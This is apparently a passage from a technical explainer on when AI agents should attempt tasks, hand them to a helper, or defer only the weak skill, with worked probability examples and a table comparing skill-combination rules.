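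The researchers propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was 0.07% above the lowest possible and 18% to 31% below that of three simple rules. They also tested it with GPT-6.1 Sol agents that chose suppliers. When searches were expensive and the person was available only a quarter of the time, its cost was 11% lower than that of a policy that ignored the delays between tasks, though results varied widely across the ten cases.

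This model assumes that each agent knows which fact it lacks and never acts on a guess, but the agents in HIL-BENCH often didn't know what they lacked and guessed. A busy helper affects the decision even without these assumptions. If waiting lowers the value of handing over from 0.3 to 0.1, the threshold in the running example falls from 0.65 to 0.55, and an agent with a 60% chance of success should attempt a task that it would otherwise hand over.

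### Handing over only the weak skill

An agent that is weak at one skill doesn't have to give up the whole task. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (Rayan and Tewari, 2025) studies models that can pass just part of a long output to an expert. In one version, the expert supplies single elements, such as the next word, and the model continues from there, so an early correction can keep it from making further errors. In the other version, the expert takes over everything from a certain point. This suits experts such as a route-planning program that can't choose one city at a time but can complete a route the model has begun. On route planning and news summaries, both versions gave a better balance of cost and accuracy than handing over whole outputs.

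Rayan and Tewari did not divide the work by skill, but the rules for combining skills show what such a division would be worth. Suppose that a helper succeeds at either skill 95% of the time, and G and L are 1:

| Rule | Agent alone | Helper does B | Helper does A | Most the agent should pay for help with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.54 | 0.855 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
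| Average | 0.75 | 0.925 | 0.775 | 0.35 |
| Additive, difficulty 2.4 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The last column compares attempting the task with help on B to attempting it alone. If the helper charged 0.5, an agent that used the average would decline the help and, if the product is correct, lose 0.13 as a result. The product and the minimum lead to nearly the same decision here, although they can lead to different decisions about whether to attempt the task alone.

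The rules differ more on the effect of replacing the stronger skill, A. Replacing it hardly helps under the product rule and doesn't help at all under the minimum rule, but it raises the chance of success from 0.55 to 0.72 under the additive rule. The additive figures assume that the helper's ability adds to the agent's in the same way as the agent's own abilities add to each other, which nobody has tested.

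The other alternative is to hand over the whole task, which is worth 0.3. If the product of the success probabilities is correct, help with B is worth 0.71 minus a deduction for using the helper, so it is better when the deduction is below 0.41. The deduction has to include the time the helper needs to understand the agent's work. Handovers can also fail when both sides do their part well, for example because the helper misreads an intermediate result. If this happens one time in five, the chance of success with help on B falls from 0.855 to 0.68, and that help is better than a full handover only if the deduction is below 0.07.

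The agent also has to be able to separate the part of the task that needs the weak skill from the rest. A programmer who can't read Japanese can have the instructions translated once. But if every error message and comment is also in Japanese, the programmer will need help repeatedly, and handing over the whole task may take less work.

When the two skills interfere with each other, the agent may not need a helper. Suppose that using both skills in one step lowers its chance of success from 0.54 to 0.43. Doing A first, writing down the result and then doing B could restore the 0.54. That would raise the expected payoff by 0.22 and usually takes little more than another call to the model. If declining the task is worth nothing, the threshold is 0.50, so separating the steps is enough to make the task worth attempting. But it doesn't fix the agent's weakness in B, and the agent would still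 need help if the threshold were 0.55 or more.
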